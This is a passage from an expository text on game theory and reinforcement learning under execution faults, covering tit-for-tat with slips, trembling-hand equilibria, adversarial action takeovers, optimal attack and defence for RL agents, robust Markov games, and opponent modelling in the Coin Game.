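A well-known strategy for this game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then repeats the other player's last move. The table gives player 1's long-run average reward per round.

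| Player 1 intends to | Player 2 always cooperates | Player 2 plays tit-for-tat | Player 2 always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3.02 | 2.99 | 0.01 |
| Play tit-for-tat | 3.02 | 2.25 | 0.99 |
| Always defect | 4.98 | 1.03 | 0.99 |

If both players use tit-for-tat and no move ever fails, they cooperate in every round. Once 1% of player 1's moves fail, player 1 earns an average of 2.25 per round, because player 2 responds to the failed moves. A designer who has seen only the earlier rounds might conclude that player 2 always cooperates, and so predict that player 1 will earn 0.99 × 3 + 0.01 × 5 = 3.02, slightly more than before the fault.

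The prediction is wrong because player 2 retaliates in the round after a slip. Player 1 retaliates in turn one round later, and the players then alternate defecting, which earns each of them 2.5 on average. This lasts until player 1 slips again. If player 1 was about to defect, the slip restores cooperation. If player 1 was about to cooperate, both players defect until the next slip, which makes them alternate again.

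In the long run, the four possible pairs of moves are equally common. Each pair follows from exactly one pair when player 1's move succeeds and from exactly one when it fails, so if the pairs are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Both players therefore average (3 + 0 + 5 + 1)/4 = 2.25, however small κ is, because rarer slips disrupt cooperation less often but also take longer to restore it.

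The size of κ still matters to a player who discounts the future, because the first slip comes after 100 rounds on average. If we weight rewards by the discount factor and rescale the weights to sum to 1, player 1's average is 2.96 for γ = 0.9 and 2.33 for γ = 0.999.

A single-agent model can also find a better policy for player 1 if its state includes player 1's last executed move, which player 2 always copies next. Garrido-Merchán solves the fault-free version of this two-state MDP. For γ = 0.6, player 1 does best to defect when player 2 is about to cooperate and to cooperate when player 2 is about to retaliate. Always cooperating is at least as good once γ reaches 2/3.

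Slips at κ = 0.01 barely change this threshold. If player 1 always intends to cooperate, it expects 3.02 in a round when player 2 cooperates and 0.01 when player 2 retaliates. Defecting against a cooperating partner gains 2 points now and loses 3.01 in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if γ is below 2/3.01, or about 0.664. If γ is higher, player 1 should always intend to cooperate and accept one round of retaliation after each slip, for a long-run average of 2.99.

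Leaving the last move out of the state produces a bad policy as well as a bad prediction. If player 2 always cooperated, player 1 would do best to defect and would earn 4.98, but this policy earns 1.03 against tit-for-tat.

Even the policy that earns 2.99 is safe only while player 2 keeps playing tit-for-tat. If player 2 learns that player 1 never retaliates, it can defect in every round, which earns it an average of 4.96 and leaves player 1 with 0.01. Player 1 can protect itself because it knows which actions it intended and so can recognise its own slips. If it accepts retaliation for these slips but retaliates against all other defections, it still earns 2.99 against tit-for-tat. Against constant defection, it soon defects too and earns 0.99.

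Player 2 cannot distinguish slips from deliberate defections. Game theorists call this imperfect monitoring, because the players see only a signal of each other's choices. Garrido-Merchán notes that players must then sometimes punish an innocent partner, so a rule that sustains cooperation has to balance deterrence against the harm from mistaken punishment. For example, a player using "grim trigger" cooperates until the other defects and then defects forever. Two such players can sustain cooperation without faults for any γ of at least 1/2, compared with 2/3 for tit-for-tat, but when faults occur, the first slip ends cooperation permanently and player 1's long-run average is only 0.99.

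The payoffs alone are not enough to predict which of these responses will occur. By the folk theorem, when there are no faults, sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any feasible pair of average payoffs above 1 in equilibrium. A designer therefore needs evidence of how the partner reacts to a defection, which a fault-free record does not contain.

### Errors that shrink to zero

The game theorist Reinhard Selten used small mistakes to choose among equilibria. In a trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, each player's policy must remain a best reply when the others make mistakes. This must hold along at least one sequence of mistake probabilities that shrink to zero, where every action always has a positive probability of being played by mistake.

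Suppose two players each choose A or B, and both earn 1 if they both choose A and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing alone. But if there is any chance that one player chooses A by mistake, the other does better with A, so only the equilibrium in which both choose A passes Selten's test.

The fault probability κ, by contrast, is a property of the equipment and does not shrink. In the lifting example of the previous section, the plan in which both agents lift passes Selten's test, because lifting remains best when mistakes are rare enough. But if a coin toss replaces 40% of agent 1's commands, the team earns 4 on average when agent 2 lifts and 4.8 when it braces. Agent 2 should therefore brace, even though the original plan is still trembling-hand perfect.

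Tit-for-tat illustrates the opposite case, in which even very rare errors change the best policy. Without slips, tit-for-tat is a best reply to itself when γ is above 2/3. Suppose one player slips and the other retaliates. If the first player continues with tit-for-tat, its payoffs from then on are 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, with a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ²). If it forgives the retaliation, cooperation resumes and the total is 3/(1 − γ), which is larger for γ above 2/3. For these values of γ, forgiving is therefore better than strict tit-for-tat whenever slips have positive probability.

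Yu and colleagues plan for an agent with a "trembling hand". They take the name from this literature but keep the error probabilities fixed and known, so their model concerns execution faults rather than equilibrium selection. Garrido-Merchán also describes a stricter test, called properness, in which worse mistakes must be less likely. This resembles learners that explore bad actions less often than good ones, but there is no reason to expect the same pattern from a broken motor.

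### An opponent who may have an ally

In the next game, one player chooses a row and the other a column at the same time. The column player then pays the row player the amount shown:

| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| **First row** | 2 | −1 |
| **Second row** | −1 | 1 |

If the row player chooses the first row with probability p, its expected payoff is 3p − 1 against the first column and 1 − 2p against the second. Both equal 0.2 at p = 0.4, so the row player can guarantee that expected payoff. The column player can prevent the row player from expecting more than 0.2 by choosing the first column with probability 0.4, so the game is worth 0.2 to the row player.

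Now suppose a uniformly random row replaces 20% of the row player's choices. If the row player intends the first row with probability x, it executes that row with probability 0.8x + 0.1. Setting x = 0.375 brings this back to 0.4, so the fault doesn't reduce what the row player can guarantee. A row player who ignores the fault and still intends the first row with probability 0.4 executes it with probability 0.42 and can guarantee only 0.16. The correction works as long as the replacement probability κ is at most 0.8. Above that, the random replacements alone select the first row with probability greater than 0.4.

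A single-agent model that averages over the column player's choices does not produce this correction. If the column player uses its best mixture, both rows are worth 0.2, so every policy looks equally good. But if the row player always chooses the same row, a column player who notices can limit its expected payoff to −0.8 for the first row or −0.7 for the second, even with the random replacements.

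The row player does worse if the column player's ally controls 20% of the row player's choices. The ally executes the second row when its partner picks the first column and the first row when its partner picks the second, so the row player receives −1 on every takeover. The value of the game is now 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × (−1) = −0.04. The row player should again intend the first row with probability 0.4. Using 0.375, the best choice under random faults, would lower its guaranteed expected payoff to −0.10.

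The damage depends on the attacker coordinating with the column player. If the attacker had to choose a row without knowing the column, every equilibrium among the three players would still be worth 0.2, because the column player's mixture would make both rows equally good.

The same method works in a zero-sum Markov game with several states. Let Q(s, a, o) be the value when the agent's action a and the opponent's action o take effect. If the opponent and the attacker coordinate, then

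V(s) = max_π min_o Σ_a π(a) [(1 − κ) Q(s, a, o) + κ min_b Q(s, b, o)]

For random faults, the average over b replaces the minimum. Both versions are still zero-sum Markov games, so value iteration solves them. We can build either kind of fault into the game, but the opponent has to remain a player. The agent may also need to randomise, unlike in the takeover model with one agent.

### An attacker who studies the policy

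Averaging out players with fixed policies also helps an attacker. Once an agent is deployed with a fixed policy, only the attacker still has choices to make, so it faces an MDP. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, use this to analyse attackers who can change the state or the agent's observation, action or reward.

They split each time step into four stages, one for each kind of attack. The attacker's state contains whatever has happened so far in the current step. For example, when the attacker is about to change an action, it knows the state, the observation and the action the agent has chosen. Because one step becomes four, the discount factor per stage is γ^(1/4). The attacker can choose only from a given set of feasible manipulations, since some changes may be physically impossible or too easy to detect. It may want to minimise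 the agent's reward or to make the agent follow a particular policy.

McMahan and colleagues prove that an optimal policy in this MDP is an optimal attack, and that the attacker never needs to randomise. If rewards take finitely many values, the size of the MDP is polynomial in the size of the original problem and the agent's policy, so the attacker can compute the attack efficiently. An attacker who does not know the environment or the agent's policy can learn the attack with standard reinforcement learning by interfering with the agent and observing the results.

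Defence is more difficult because the attacker can solve a new MDP whenever the agent's policy changes. The paper models it as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a policy first and the other then chooses its best reply. If the attacker can change only actions and wants to minimise the agent's return, the defence satisfies

V(s) = max_a min_{ã ∈ B(s, a)} Q(s, ã)

where B(s, a) is the set of actions that the attacker can substitute for a in state s, including a itself. There is no fault probability, because the attacker may interfere at every step. If B(s, a) always contains every action, the agent has no influence at all.

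Suppose a machine has five settings, worth 6, 7, 6, 0 and 10, and the attacker can shift the chosen setting by at most one place without being detected. The fifth setting is best without an attack, but the attacker would change it to the fourth, worth 0. The agent should choose one of the first two settings, which guarantee at least 6. As in the takeover model, the agent avoids states in which a bad action is available, but here it also avoids actions that are easy to change into bad ones.

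McMahan and colleagues show that computing the best defence is NP-hard in general, and that even finding an approximate one is hard when the attacker can falsify observations, so that the agent must act without knowing the true state. Without observation attacks, they show that the best defence that depends only on the current state can be computed in polynomial time, because the players effectively take turns.

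### When each player fears its own worst case

In a Stackelberg defence, one agent prepares for one attacker. Robust Markov games describe the many games in which every player is uncertain about the environment, including how commands will fail, and wants a policy that works in the worst case. They replace the known rewards and transition probabilities of a Markov game with uncertainty sets, as robust MDPs do for a single agent.

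Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, describe the uncertainty as an extra player called "nature", which chooses rewards and transition probabilities to harm each agent separately. Each player i has its own value, which satisfies

Vᵢ(s) = max_πᵢ min_(Rᵢ, P) Σ_a πᵢ(aᵢ | s) π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ | s) [Rᵢ(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, a) Vᵢ(s′)]

where a is the joint action and the minimum is over the uncertainty sets for state s. If the other players' policies are fixed, player i faces a robust MDP. In a robust equilibrium, every player's policy is a best reply in this sense. Zhang and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists when rewards are discounted, there are finitely many states and actions, and the uncertainty sets are compact.

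These worst cases may contradict one another. In the two-by-two game above, suppose both players know that 20% of the row player's choices fail, but neither knows what replaces them. In the row player's worst case, it loses 1 whenever a choice is replaced, and it can guarantee itself an average payoff of −0.04. In the column player's worst case, it loses 2 in the first column and 1 in the second whenever a choice is replaced, and it can only limit its average loss to 0.44. In an ordinary zero-sum game, the most one player can guarantee itself equals the lowest amount to which the other can limit it. Roch and Wang (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Games with Average Reward*, point out that this equality fails in robust games because the players have different worst cases.

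A robust equilibrium also gives weaker protection than the defence against allied attackers, because it protects a player from uncertainty about the fault only if the other player keeps to its policy. At the equilibrium in this example, the row player intends the first row with probability 0.35, and the column player chooses the first column with probability 0.4. The row player then expects at least −0.04, whatever replaces its failed choices. But if the column player switches to always choosing the first column, the row player's worst case falls to −0.16. Intending the first row with probability 0.4 would guarantee the row player at least −0.04, whatever replaces its failed choices and whatever the column player does.

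Computing a robust equilibrium can be much harder than solving a zero-sum game. McMahan, Artiglio and Xie (2024) prove in *Roping in Uncertainty* that it is PPAD-hard even for two-player zero-sum games with one state, one step and uncertain rewards. It is therefore at least as hard as finding an equilibrium of a general two-player game, for which no polynomial-time algorithm is known.

The reason is that any two-player game with rewards A and B can be converted into a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards whose robust equilibria are exactly the equilibria of the original game. First, subtract a constant from B so that A + B is never positive, which does not change the equilibria. Then let the amount the second player pays the first be anything from A to −B in each cell. The first player's worst case is receiving A, and the second's is paying −B, which is a reward of B. McMahan and colleagues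 also show that the problem is PPAD-hard when only the transition probabilities are uncertain and the game has two steps.

Their paper identifies an easier class of robust zero-sum games, in which an equilibrium can be computed in polynomial time because the effect of uncertainty on the worst-case reward splits into one term for each player's policy. Games with common uncertainty sets, such as those that limit the total or the largest change in the rewards, belong to this class. More generally, the paper shows that finding a robust equilibrium is equivalent to finding an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which each player incurs a penalty that depends on the policies. Many learning methods already use such penalties to make training more stable, so some of the policies they produce are also robust to particular changes in the rewards.

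The two-by-two game with unknown replacements has this structure because the worst result of a failed choice depends only on the column. We can therefore find its robust equilibrium by solving a single zero-sum game. This may not work in games with more than one step, since the two players' worst-case values for the next state need not sum to zero.

An equilibrium is also less certain to exist when players care about their long-run average reward, as in our calculation for the prisoner's dilemma. Roch and Wang prove that some two-player robust games with average rewards have no equilibrium in policies that depend only on the current state. Such an equilibrium exists if the uncertainty set is compact and convex and play can reach every state from every other, whatever the players do and whichever transition probabilities apply. Roch and Wang also prove existence under a weaker condition on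 how the states connect, and relate these equilibria to those of discounted robust games as γ approaches 1.

### Keeping a belief about the adversary

An agent can estimate its opponent's policy during play and re-plan as the estimate changes, instead of assuming that the opponent is fixed or preparing for the worst. *Robust sequential decision-making in adversarial environments* (Ružejnikov and Guy, 2026) takes this approach using a threatened MDP, which models a game from one agent's point of view. The environment's transition probabilities are fixed, but the adversary's policy may change.

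After each step, the agent sees the adversary's action and counts how often the adversary has chosen each action in each state. Every count starts at one, and the agent estimates an action's probability in a state by dividing its count by the total for that state. The agent plans as if this estimate were exact and updates its values after each step. It can estimate unknown transition probabilities in the same way.

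What the agent can learn depends on what the state contains. If the state in the prisoner's dilemma does not include past moves, tit-for-tat looks like a partner who cooperates with some probability, and the agent plans to defect. If the state includes the agent's own last move, the agent soon learns from its estimates that player 2 retaliates, and a patient agent plans to cooperate.

However, Ružejnikov and Guy's value equation can overvalue future states, because it treats the agent as if it will see the adversary's move before choosing its own. The players move simultaneously, but the equation takes the agent's best action separately for each action of the adversary and then averages the results. In the two-by-two game, against a column player who chooses the first column with probability 0.4, this gives 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 1.4, although either row is worth only 0.2. The agent correctly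 averages before maximising when it picks its current action, but it may still head for states that the equation overvalues.

The experiments use a version of the Coin Game, in which two players on a seven-by-seven grid compete for two coins. A player wins 5 points by collecting both and loses 0.1 points for each step. Both players' moves go in the intended direction 70% of the time and in one of the other three directions otherwise. In some tests, a player can also push a neighbouring rival two cells away. Each result is an average over 1,000 runs of 40,000 episodes.

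An agent that was given these execution probabilities but had to learn the adversary's policy did almost as well as one that was given both. It beat simple programs that always headed for the nearest coin, as well as two kinds of Q-learning. Knowledge of the random fault made a large difference in these tests. An agent that also had to learn the transition probabilities still did better than the Q-learners, but it lost to the coin-seeking programs, which were given the coins' locations.

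Most games ended in draws. Ružejnikov and Guy suggest that the weaker agent played for a draw when it could not win, to avoid losing. But by their description of the rewards, a draw and a loss both give zero reward, apart from the step penalties, so the agent had no direct reason to prefer a draw.

The method works best when the adversary's policy eventually settles, as Ružejnikov and Guy assume. Old observations count as much as new ones, so the longer the adversary behaves consistently, the longer the agent takes to notice a change. If the adversary cooperates for 1,000 rounds and then starts defecting in the same state, the agent needs another 1,000 rounds before it considers defection as likely as cooperation. Ružejnikov and Guy propose giving old observations less weight over time, but leave this to future work.
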